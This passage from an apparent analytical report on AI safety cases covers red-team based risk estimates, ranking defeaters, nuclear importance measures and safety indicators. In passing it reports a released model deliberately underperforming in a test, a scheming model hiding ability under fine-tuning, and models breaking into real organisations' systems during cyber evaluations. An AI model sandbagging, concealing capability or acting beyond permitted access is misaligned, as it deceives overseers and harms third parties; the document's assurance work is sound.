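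When a gap appears, the developer has to work out whether it affects the safety case. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak posted on social media. The incident team could check whether the case written at release already allows for such an event, and decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. This works only if the case lists the kinds of attack the red team tried. If it states only that "extensive red-teaming" found no problems, the incident team has nothing to compare the new attack with.

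### From red-team results to risk after release

Failed attacks in a test do not directly establish how much risk a system poses in the world. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows one way to estimate that risk from test results. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue inability and argues instead that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. The adversaries in this control argument are people, so the red team can imitate them more realistically than at RobotCorp, where testers must stand in for a model whose intentions nobody knows.

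Clymer and colleagues do not ask whether the red team can defeat the safeguards. They assume that it sometimes will, and measure how long it takes. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Each tester then tries to get useful answers, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. A separate exercise estimates how much time an attacker would lose through account bans. Combining the results gives E(r), the extra time that the safeguards impose on someone who wants answers to r requests. (This E is a length of time and has nothing to do with RobotCorp's E.)

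The developer feeds this into a model of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts at serious misuse per year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The integral is the chance that a typical attempt succeeds. Safeguards reduce it by shifting the curve p(t) to the right. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, then

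p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

which means that the attacker makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist if there were no assistant at all. (The printed formula for that baseline contains the curve for the assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can make five a day, so an assistant without safeguards would provide them in 20 days. Suppose also that the red team's results imply that the safeguards add 40 days, for a total of 60. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, and the answers are all that an attacker needs, the safeguards prevent five-sixths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

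Suppose the red team overlooked an easier method that adds only five days. An attack would then take 25 days in total, and perhaps 25% of attackers would persist that long. The true number of successes would be five times the estimate. Every step of the calculation would still be correct, and the error would come entirely from the method the red team missed.

Clymer and colleagues therefore include several claims about the red team and its test. The requests must represent those of real attackers, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use, and the model must behave in the test as it does after release. The testers must be more competent on average than novice attackers, have comparable resources and try hard. To support the claim that they try hard, the developer pays them large sums for succeeding and gives them no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer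 the model to pass. The attacker considered is a novice with less than $30,000, so the results would not support a claim about professional criminals or states.

However, the novice may have help, because many skilled people will look for weaknesses after release and some will publish what they find. So the developer keeps the red team working throughout deployment and lets it search for methods that others have discovered. Each new success changes E(r) and therefore the estimate of risk. The developer then only has to assume that its testers will learn about new attacks about as quickly as real attackers do, not that coverage was complete on the day of release.

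The developer also commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because serious misuse takes a novice a long time even with the assistant's help. The case therefore needs both a measurement of the risk and a forecast that it will stay below the threshold for at least the month a correction might take.

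The two-month margin assumes that the number of attempts stays constant after the safeguards fail. This looks doubtful, because a widely publicised failure might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Risk is proportional to the number of attempts, a, so tripling the attempts would eventually triple the risk, and it would cross the threshold sooner. The developer could allow for this by running the simulation with a higher number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their model's assumptions are false but think that all of them can be made conservative. They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too many cautious choices would produce another kind of false alarm, in which companies restrict models that are safe enough.

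The approach suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. If a few answers were enough, a single weakness could lead to harm before the red team found it. If an attacker could finish in days, a month-long response would be too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave these faster threats as an open question.

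## Ranking assumptions by how much depends on them

A developer that has listed the assumptions in its safety case still has to decide which matter most. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues published a method for a closely related task, deciding which defeaters to investigate first while still writing the case. The method scores a defeater partly by how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the defeater were refuted, so it needs a way to work out how confidence in the lower-level claims affects confidence in the top one.

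### Carrying confidence up the argument

For this step they took two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby. Suppose a claim C follows from subclaims S₁ to Sₙ together with a side-claim W. The argument supports C only if all of these are true, so

P(C) = P(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ)

If they are independent, the probabilities multiply. This is the product rule:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The result is the confidence in C that this argument provides. It may be lower than the probability that C is true, because C might be true for a reason outside the argument.

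The second rule does not need independence. The argument fails if at least one of its parts is false, and the chance of that is no greater than the sum of the parts' separate chances of being false. If two parts each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 20% if they never fail together, 19% if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together. Writing "doubt" for one minus confidence, the sum-of-doubts rule is

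P(C) ≥ 1 − (doubt in W + doubt in S₁ + … + doubt in Sₙ)

The two sides are equal when no two failures can happen together. Barrett and colleagues say instead that they are equal when the failures are independent, which is very nearly true when the doubts are small.

They tried both rules on the claim that a developer can take its model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. The fragment has seven parts, to which they gave invented probabilities:

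| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff detect the attack in time | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case in time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline in time | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Each activity starts as soon as the last one ends | none | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the seven figures in the last column gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. Both results are too low to justify releasing a model, even though none of the seven figures looks alarming alone.

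Under either rule, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. The product rule gives the seventh root of 0.95, which is 0.9927, and the sum rule gives 1 − 0.05/7, or 0.9929. With 120 parts, each would need about 99.96%. No expert can tell 99.96% confidence in a side-claim from 99.9%, but 120 parts at 99.9% each would give only 89% overall.

The rules also give more careful arguments lower confidence. If a team splits one vague step into two precise ones and has 90% confidence in each, the product is 81%, even if the team also had 90% confidence in the original step. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to compensate by raising the result by hand, but the result then depends on how large an adjustment those authors choose.

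Dependence between the parts has an even larger effect. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same people and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. If the parts tend to hold or fail together, the true figure is above 0.17. It could be as high as 0.6, the confidence in the weakest part, if every other part held whenever that one did. Depending on how the parts are related, the same seven numbers are compatible with any figure from 0 to 0.6.

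### The order of investigation

In the first step of Barrett and colleagues' three-step method, the team deals with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument. In the second, it deals with those that would force wide changes to the system or the argument if true, because such changes can make earlier work worthless. In the cyber template, for example, a doubt about whether the tasks and the pass mark are the only things that matter would come well before a suspected bug in the scoring program.

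The team then scores the remaining defeaters:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the team's estimate of how likely the defeater is to be true. Impact is the gain in top-level confidence if the team refutes it. Effort is a judgement, between 0 and 1, of how much work it will take to settle whether the defeater is true. The team chooses the three weights in advance.

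The worked example compares two defeaters in the seven-part fragment. D1 is that some past attacks went undetected for weeks, which undermines the evidence on detection. D2 is that managers under commercial pressure may ignore the shutdown protocol. Refuting D1 would raise the evidence on detection from 0.6 to 0.85, while refuting D2 would raise the evidence on shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9.

| | D1: undetected attacks | D2: ignored protocol |
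|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Overall confidence if refuted | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score with all weights at 1 | 1.38 | 0.85 |

D1 therefore comes first. The impacts are differences between rounded figures. Without rounding, they are 0.073 and 0.022, and the scores become 1.37 and 0.84. Leaving impact out gives scores of 1.25 and 0.81, so the order stays the same, partly because the impacts are so small compared with the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and advise teams to test how sensitive the scores are to the weights. In this example, however, no positive weights could reverse the order, because D1 is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort.

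The weight on effort, w₃, also has no effect on the ranking, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team short of resources might be more sensitive to effort, but raising w₃ would not help that team. The team would have to raise effort to a power, or set a limit on the work it can take on.

The numerator also adds probability, which is the chance that the defeater is true, to impact, which is the benefit if it is false. As a result, a defeater that is almost certainly true but makes no difference can outrank one that is fairly likely and would ruin the case. Multiplying the probability by the loss if the defeater is true would be more natural, but in a fragment like this one every loss is the same, so the loss would not help rank the defeaters.

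It is also unclear which defeaters reach the scoring stage. Barrett and colleagues classify D2 as an attack on the side-claim that the shutdown drill represents real conditions. They judge that it doesn't affect a reasoning step, so it moves on to scoring. But without the side-claim, the successful drill gives no reason to believe that a real shutdown would work. A stricter reader could decide that D2 does affect a reasoning step and investigate it before D1, whatever the scores. This choice matters for frontier AI because many of the most doubtful assumptions are side-claims, including the assumption that testers drew out a model's full ability.

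### Where the probabilities came from

The probabilities for D1 and D2 are made up, but Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate real ones for the eight defeaters in the cyber template. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of all the answers and then revise their own. They had no human experts available, so they used a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and assigned them 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.

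The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured copies whose answers varied least between rounds. Barrett and colleagues regard this consistency as a sign of reliability, but the weighting also favours copies that ignore the others' answers, which partly defeats the purpose of having rounds.

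They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the website's forecasters, even though the forecasters had more recent information. The panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed widely, but this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

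Good calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. This concern applies to the panel because it gave less extreme probabilities than the website did.

Seven of the eight defeater estimates were between 62% and 73%. Adjacent estimates among these seven differ by one to four points, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was four to seven points. The panel clearly separated only one defeater from the rest, giving a 19% chance that a scheming model could hide its ability even after fine-tuning.

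That estimate is now a poor guide to priorities. The model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and a released model has since deliberately underperformed in a test. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues rated a model's recognizing that it is being tested as a high-severity defeater for an inability argument.

Still, the 19% was for a narrower event than sandbagging, because the model has to underperform and also resist training meant to reveal what it can do. Underperformance now looks more likely than it did, but fine-tuning on correct solutions has worked well against models that researchers taught to sandbag. One could reasonably think 19% is too low for the strongest current models, but the evidence doesn't support a specific alternative. There may be no single right figure, since the probability depends on the model and on the quality of the fine-tuning.

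A ranking based on the original estimate would have kept this defeater near the bottom. With equal weights and equal effort, its impact would need to be 0.54 higher than the most probable defeater's for the two to rank equally, and the largest impact in the seven-part fragment was 0.07. The developer should therefore record the date and model for each estimate, and re-estimate when either is out of date.

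### Why tracking needs a different order

In Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues follow, the top claim has no support until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The score only sets the order in which the team investigates defeaters, whereas a developer choosing which assumptions to monitor will leave some out permanently.

Effort has a different role in monitoring. Dividing by effort makes sense early on, when a quick check might reveal a fatal flaw. Suppose a bug in the scoring program has a probability of 0.3, an impact of 0.05 and an effort of 0.1, which gives a score of 3.5. Suppose also that outsiders may have found much better ways to draw out the model's ability, with a probability of 0.6, the same impact and an effort of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.8. The team is right to look for the bug first. But once the team has fixed it,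 they have nothing left to track as long as nobody changes the program, whereas they face the question of better ways to draw out the model's ability again with every new scaffold.

The formula also has no term for how quickly an assumption can become false. Imagine two assumptions with the same score at release, each with a 5% chance of being false. The first is about a fixed set of test results, so whether it is true cannot change. The second has a 10% chance of becoming false each month that it still holds. After six months, the chance of being false is still 5% for the first but about 50% for the second (1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁶).

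The effort of tracking an assumption still matters, because the developer has to keep doing it. A week-long test that is manageable once becomes a burden if the developer must repeat it every month for each version of a model. But a developer should first ask what it would lose by missing a change, and only then whether it has the resources to check often enough. Otherwise it will fill its list with assumptions that are easy to measure.

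### Chains and shared assumptions

Ranking assumptions by how much confidence would be lost if each one failed doesn't work for the seven-part fragment. Every part is necessary, so if any one fails, whether that is the 0.6 part or one of the 0.9 parts, the product falls from 0.17 to 0.

Zero here means the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The developer might still be able to take the model offline within a week, but this argument would give no reason to think so.

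Losses differ only when an argument has alternatives. Suppose a top claim has two branches, either of which would be enough to support it. The developer has 0.9 confidence in the stronger branch and 0.8 in the weaker one, and both rely on a shared assumption that it holds with 0.9 confidence. If the three are independent, the overall confidence is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.88

If the stronger branch fails, confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the weaker branch fails, it falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the shared assumption fails, it falls to 0. The developer is equally confident in the stronger branch and the shared assumption, so they could not tell from the probabilities alone that the shared assumption matters much more.

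Roughly speaking, a lack of either stealth or situational awareness would be enough to support Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, but the evidence on both comes from the same kind of test.

A diagram can hide this, because authors usually draw a safety case as a tree in which each branch has its own supporting claims. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a claim established in one place may be used in many others, and that the argument is then no longer a tree. If the developer draws the shared assumption twice, once under each branch, and treats the copies as independent, the branches come to 0.81 and 0.72. The overall confidence appears to be

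1 − (0.19 × 0.28) = 0.95

The developer now puts its doubt at 5%, when it is really 12%. The ranking is also wrong, because the failure of one copy appears to leave confidence at 0.72 or 0.81, so the shared assumption looks no more important than the branches.

Merging duplicates can also shorten the list. The rough estimate of 120 assumptions in a full safety case came from 30 sets of test tasks with four side-claims each. If the same team used the same tools and scoring program throughout, the 30 statements that testing drew out the model's full ability are largely one assumption, and so are the 30 about scoring. That leaves 60 specific assumptions and two shared ones. The merged statements aren't identical, since a longer run might help a model greatly in mathematics and hardly at all in software engineering. But tracking the shared method closely, with a few checks on particular tasks,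 makes more sense than treating the 30 copies as unrelated.

A developer can find some shared assumptions by searching for the same words in different branches, but others have no common wording. For example, two claims may depend on the same supplier, log file or overworked team. For each pair of branches, a reviewer can ask what single event would make both fail, and add that event to the list even if the case doesn't mention it.

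### What nuclear engineers measure

Engineers at nuclear plants have long faced a similar problem. They use models to estimate the frequency of accidents such as reactor core damage, and they want to know which of thousands of components deserve special care. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguish two measures of a component's importance. Risk reduction worth measures how far the risk would fall if the component never failed, and they recommend it for choosing what to improve. Risk achievement worth measures how far the risk would rise if the component had failed, and they recommend it for deciding what to maintain and keep reliable.

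The same distinction applies to safety cases. Impact in Barrett and colleagues' formula is a reduction measure because it measures the improvement from removing a doubt. A developer who monitors an assumption wants to keep the confidence it already has, so an achievement measure fits better.

Both measures are ratios. If R is the present risk, then

achievement worth = R if the component has failed / R

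reduction worth = R / R if the component is perfect

Engineers also use the Fussell-Vesely measure, which is the share of the risk that involves a component, and the Birnbaum measure, which is the difference in risk between a failed component and a perfect one. The table below uses doubt instead of risk and covers the case with two branches, where the doubt is 0.118 before rounding. The Fussell-Vesely column shows the share of that doubt that would disappear if the part were certain.

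| | Achievement worth | Reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | 8.5 | 5.9 | 83% | 0.98 |
| Stronger branch | 2.4 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.18 |
| Weaker branch | 1.6 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.09 |

The shared assumption ranks first on all four measures, but the ranking of the two branches depends on the measure. They tie on reduction worth and Fussell-Vesely because making either branch certain would bring the overall confidence to 0.9. The stronger branch ranks higher on achievement worth and Birnbaum because losing it would lower the overall confidence more. A developer could therefore choose either branch for further research but should prefer to track the stronger one, other things being equal.

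The percentages depend on the definition of Fussell-Vesely. Another common version counts every combination of failures that includes the component, which gives 85% for the shared assumption and 17% for each branch. Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature doesn't always define importance measures consistently.

No measure of this kind gives a useful ranking of the parts in a chain. In the seven-part fragment, the doubt is 0.83 and every part has an achievement worth of 1.2. Reduction worth differs between parts, but it only ranks them from least to most certain, an order the developer already knew.

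In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards notes that engineers usually calculate importance for one component at a time, although a group can matter even when none of its members does. The two branches illustrate this, because losing either leaves confidence above 0.7 but losing both reduces it to zero. The committee also warns that a gap in the risk model distorts the rankings. For a safety case, this means that an unstated assumption gets no rank, however much depends on it.

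Cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. In an example from the committee, a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely value exceeds 0.1, its achievement worth exceeds 100, or it passes a lower mark on both. These numbers don't transfer to safety cases. All three parts of the earlier example would exceed 0.1 on Fussell-Vesely. None could exceed 100 on achievement worth, because doubt starts at 0.118 and can't rise above 1, which caps the ratio at 8.5. Nuclear engineers can get very high ratios because the accidents they model are rare.

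For these reasons, an expert panel that knows the plant makes the final decision. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted that panel to see the results of alternative methods and how much the rankings change under different choices. A panel for an AI system could work the same way. For example, it could move an assumption up the list if its members know that the team responsible for that assumption is about to lose half its staff.

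Some nuclear operators used Top Event Prevention Analysis instead of importance measures. It identifies the sets of components that can prevent an accident. Youngblood compares the two approaches in *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases* and describes difficulties in interpreting classifications based on importance measures. In the example, the analysis would identify two sets of assumptions that are each enough to support the claim: the shared assumption with the stronger branch, and the shared assumption with the weaker one. A developer that can track only two things should track one of these sets, because tracking both branches without the shared assumption would leave it with no complete argument that it knows to be intact. The committee thought that this approach might also encourage defence in depth, which here would mean keeping both sets intact.

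### Severity without a formula

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording a defeater, developed from a review of 46 papers. The form covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when it arises, where it applies and how the developer will respond. It separates severity, which is how much the defeater damages the reasoning, from impact, which includes consequences such as a failure spreading to other claims. Whoever fills in the form also records likelihood, and may express all three in words, in a matrix or on a scale used in their industry.

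Unlike Barrett and colleagues' score, the form has fields for the event that would trigger the defeater, how often it occurs and the stage of the system's life at which it matters. An author could record that a new public scaffold would reopen the question of elicitation, and that one could appear at any time after release. Gohar and colleagues observe that current frameworks typically have no way to return to a speculative defeater when conditions change.

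One example is a drone that combines radar, optical and radio sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would provide redundancy. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions, and the card rates its severity as moderate to high. A reviewer who read only that "sensor fusion may be unreliable" would not have learned that the supposedly redundant sensors shared a weakness.

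Gohar and colleagues suggest using the number of affected claims as a rough guide to severity. This could help a developer find shared assumptions, but the count can mislead because, in a chain, an assumption at the bottom has more claims above it than one near the top, even though the failure of either defeats the conclusion. Counting the separate branches that depend on an assumption would be more informative. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues' method generally favours defeaters high in the argument, because fixing them may make the lower ones irrelevant. This is a sensible way to save work on a draft, but it doesn't help much in predicting which assumptions are likely to fail after release.

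Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two detailed cases and leave user studies for later. They warn that a developer could still game the process by recording many minor defeaters and omitting a serious one. The ratings are also judgements, so two reviewers may disagree about whether a defeater is moderate or high, just as they may disagree about whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.8.

### Whether to use numbers

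Many people who write safety cases are sceptical of putting numbers on their confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners from industries such as carmaking, aviation and defence. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people outside the field may trust it. Others doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable probabilities, or that they could defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator.

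Another objection is the amount of work. Diemert and colleagues cite an industrial case with about 500 nodes. One method they describe needs four numbers for each node at the bottom of the argument and three for every other node, so a case of that size would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers. Few reviewers would check them all. The simpler rules that Barrett and colleagues used need far fewer, but only because they ignore how the parts affect one another.

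The interviews are weaker evidence about how well the methods work. The practitioners came from the researchers' own professional networks, and only two of the 19 had used a quantitative method on a real system. One of the two found it useful to give experts a starting estimate and ask them to correct it, and the other's opinion was unclear, so at least 12 of the 13 critics had never used such a method on a real system. But the critics have independent support. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and got implausible results from all of them after changing the inventors' own examples.

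Barrett and colleagues also became more cautious in practice, rating RobotCorp's defeaters only in words and judging the case too immature for confidence figures. That judgment seems right, since most of the evidence the figures would describe did not exist yet.

Numerical confidence values are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a model is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the claims in an unfinished case deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, then changing them one at a time to see which have the largest effect. The author might find that a claim with three paragraphs of justification makes almost no difference, or that two branches fail together. These findings don't depend on 95% being the right figure.

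Most of the ranking in the two-branch case doesn't depend on exact probabilities. If the shared assumption fails, confidence falls to zero. If one branch fails, some confidence remains as long as the other branch and the shared assumption have any support. Losing branch A lowers confidence more than losing branch B whenever the developer has more confidence in A, whether the figures are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.6 and 0.5, so the experts only have to agree on which branch is stronger.

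In a long chain, the argument's structure gives no reason to rank one assumption above another, so the developer also has to judge how likely each is to become false before the next check. An expert's guess of this likelihood deserves as much suspicion as any other probability in the case. Records of past changes are better evidence where they exist. If engineers have widened an agent's access in four of the last six months, the assumption that its access will stay fixed belongs near the top of the list, however confident the original authors were.

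## Turning an assumption into something measurable

An assumption can rank near the top of the list and still be impossible to track. To track it, something observable has to change when the assumption fails and before the harm occurs, and somebody has to be able to act on that change.

One assumption that failed in 2026 met all three conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the company told its Claude models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the tests, and models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A script that tried to load a web page from the test machine would probably have shown within seconds that it was online, and staff could then have postponed the test. Anthropic acknowledged that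 checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped.

Water engineers planning for climate change must also decide in advance which signs of change should make them act. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* assesses possible signs by their measurability, timeliness, reliability, "convincibility" and institutional connectivity. The last two are easy to forget, but an early and accurate measurement achieves nothing if managers don't believe it or if it never reaches anyone with the authority to respond. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* adds completeness and parsimony, which conflict because every extra measurement makes the monitoring more complete but takes up someone's time.

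### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to include safety performance indicators in their safety cases. Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, and Aaron Kane define these indicators in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Each indicator must have a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on which side of the threshold the value falls. If the value falls on the wrong side, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

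Most of the numbers a company collects don't meet this definition. Passengers like a car that corners smoothly, but smoothness may have little to do with crashes, so Koopman and Kane class it as a general performance metric. The share of pedestrians a camera misses becomes an indicator only once someone works out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for. For an AI developer, the number of alerts the security team closes each week is a performance metric. It could improve while safety got worse if the team read alerts less carefully to close them faster.

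Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add that an indicator needs a stated exposure, meaning the period or number of events it covers. In their example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway using an AI vision system, and a safety mechanism switches that system off when it goes wrong. The mechanism failed in 8 of 32 tests, and Denney and Pai set its threshold at two failures in ten taxi operations. This threshold is strict, because a mechanism as reliable as the tests suggested would exceed it by chance about 47% of the time. Whoever sets a threshold should work out how often the indicator would cross it by chance while the assumption still holds, and how often the indicator would stay within it after the assumption has failed.

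A violated indicator shows that a claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). Choosing indicators that change early partly addresses this. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators measure something that changes sooner, such as how often a sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it recommends comparing the two kinds, which shows whether the leading indicators predict the lagging ones.

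Denney and Pai's aircraft shows why an accident-free record isn't enough. Suppose the operators want to clear the runway faster, so they let the aircraft stray further before switching off the vision system, and they brake later. The calculated chance of running off the side rises from 1.6 to 24 in 100,000 taxi operations, but a thousand operations at the higher rate would still pass without an accident about 79% of the time. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift". They advise operators who relax a safeguard to keep counting failures against the original requirement, because otherwise the indicator becomes more lenient too.

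### One assumption, from wording to response

Barrett and colleagues' fragment of a cyber safety case includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. The table shows how a developer might track this claim. The 24-hour figure comes from the claim, and the other details are illustrative.

| Step | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Wording | Staff identify every new type of attack that uses the model within 24 hours of the attacker's first hostile action |
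| Observable | Hours between that action and the entry in the incident log |
| Data sources | Practice attacks, investigations of real attacks, reports from other companies and from victims |
| Threshold | 24 hours, with a warning level at 12 |
| Trigger | Any attack, real or practice, that takes over 24 hours to detect, or two practice attacks in a row that take over 12 |
| Owner | A named manager outside the monitoring team who has authority to restrict the model |
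| Response | Restrict cyber-related use the same day, find the cause, then repair the monitoring or withdraw the claim |

The original wording doesn't say when the day begins, and the claim can be true or false depending on the starting point. Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Detection took one day from the start of the review, but around three months from the earliest break-in, which happened in April. A developer could honestly report either figure. The break-ins were accidents during testing and the models used basic techniques, so these cases don't show how long a customer's novel attack would go unnoticed.

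Developers also need to state the assumption in the safety documents people will use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only 50% on this point, partly because its framework left the details of its assumptions to other publications.

The observable is flawed because the average delay includes only attacks that staff have found. Better record-keeping won't fix this, since nobody knows when an attack started until they find it. If staff found four attacks after ten hours each, and a fifth has been running undetected since spring, the average delay in the log is still ten hours.

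Practice attacks avoid this, because the people who plant the traces know when they planted them. But a few drills prove little. After twelve monthly drills without a miss, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its monitoring misses no more than 22% of such attacks. A year of weekly drills without a miss would lower that to about 6%. Drills also include only attacks that staff can imagine, so the developer should compare detection times in drills with those in real cases. If staff detect practice attacks in six hours and real ones in three weeks, the drills are too easy.

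### The seven-day time budget

The 24-hour threshold comes from a larger claim, that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Barrett and colleagues allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown:

1 + 5 + 1 = 7

The time budget leaves no room for handovers. If the security team takes half a day to hand over to the people who revise the case, and they take half a day to reach the people who run the shutdown, the total is eight days and the claim is false, even though every team met its deadline. The handovers therefore need their own indicator. The 12-hour warning level gives staff a chance to fix slow detection while the claim still holds.

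As the defeater about undetected attacks warns, detection can take weeks. If it takes three, the sum becomes

21 + 5 + 1 = 27

Faster revision and shutdown can't rescue the claim, because 21 days is already three times the budget.

The companion claim, that a novel attack would cost no more than $1 billion in those seven days, then fails too. Its evidence counts losses only from detection onwards, so it omits the first three weeks. If losses built up evenly at the highest rate the claim allows, they would reach about $3.9 billion over 27 days. Actual losses might be far higher, or far lower if the attackers spent those weeks spreading quietly. The developer has no evidence either way and would have to withdraw the seven-day claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest reducing the model's ability to cause novel attacks and then collecting new evidence.

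For shorter delays, the developer could change the order of events. If it suspended the model first and revised the safety case afterwards, it would need one day after detection instead of six. Detection could then take up to six days without exceeding the budget. But every false alarm would take the product offline for as long as the revision lasts.

A developer can also respond with measures milder than suspension. For self-driving vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from driving more slowly, through keeping out of certain areas, to grounding the whole fleet. An AI developer could likewise start by blocking some cyber-related requests or limiting them to vetted customers. None of these responses works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. For those copies, tracking could warn potential victims but couldn't keep the seven-day claim true.

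Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. If a second violation occurs before staff have finished analysing the first, they are falling behind and need to take emergency measures at once. If the same violation recurs after staff respond, the response didn't work.

### Assumptions that resist measurement

No indicator changes when a list of risk models becomes incomplete. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest watching for cases in which a high-level claim fails while every indicator beneath it looks normal, because the harm must then have come by a route that nobody was measuring. These cases are worth recording, but the developer learns of the gap only after the claim has failed.

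Comparing independent sources can give an earlier hint. Barrett and colleagues mention two ways to find new attacks: software that analyses chat groups on the dark web, and intelligence shared by companies' security teams. Suppose the first finds 12 new types of attack, the second finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The first source found 6 of the second source's 10, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all new types, there are about 20 in total. The two sources together found 16, so about four remain unknown. This works only if the sources are independent. If both tend to detect the attacks that attackers boast about, both will miss the ones attackers keep quiet about, and the true number of unknown types will be higher than four.

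Rare events pose a different problem. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, it may be the one the case allowed for or the start of a trend, and only data from the whole fleet can help to tell which. Even with fleet data, telling them apart takes time, because a fleet that meets the target exactly would still have two or more incidents in its first 100 million kilometres about 26% of the time. It would have four or more only about 2% of the time, so that many would be hard to attribute to chance.

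Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose a new type of attack appears once every two years on average, and the developer is 80% sure that its monitoring works. Broken monitoring would never report anything, but working monitoring would also report nothing in the 61% of years when no new type of attack appeared. After a silent year, the developer should therefore be only 71% sure that the monitoring works, though a manager would probably count the year as a success. Drills help because they test the monitoring more often than real attacks do.

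The problem gets worse when the indicator depends on the monitor it is supposed to check, for example if the developer calculates detection delays from the monitor's own log. Anthropic's review had a related problem. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August the company discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The larger scan is much better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on how well the scan recognises an incident.

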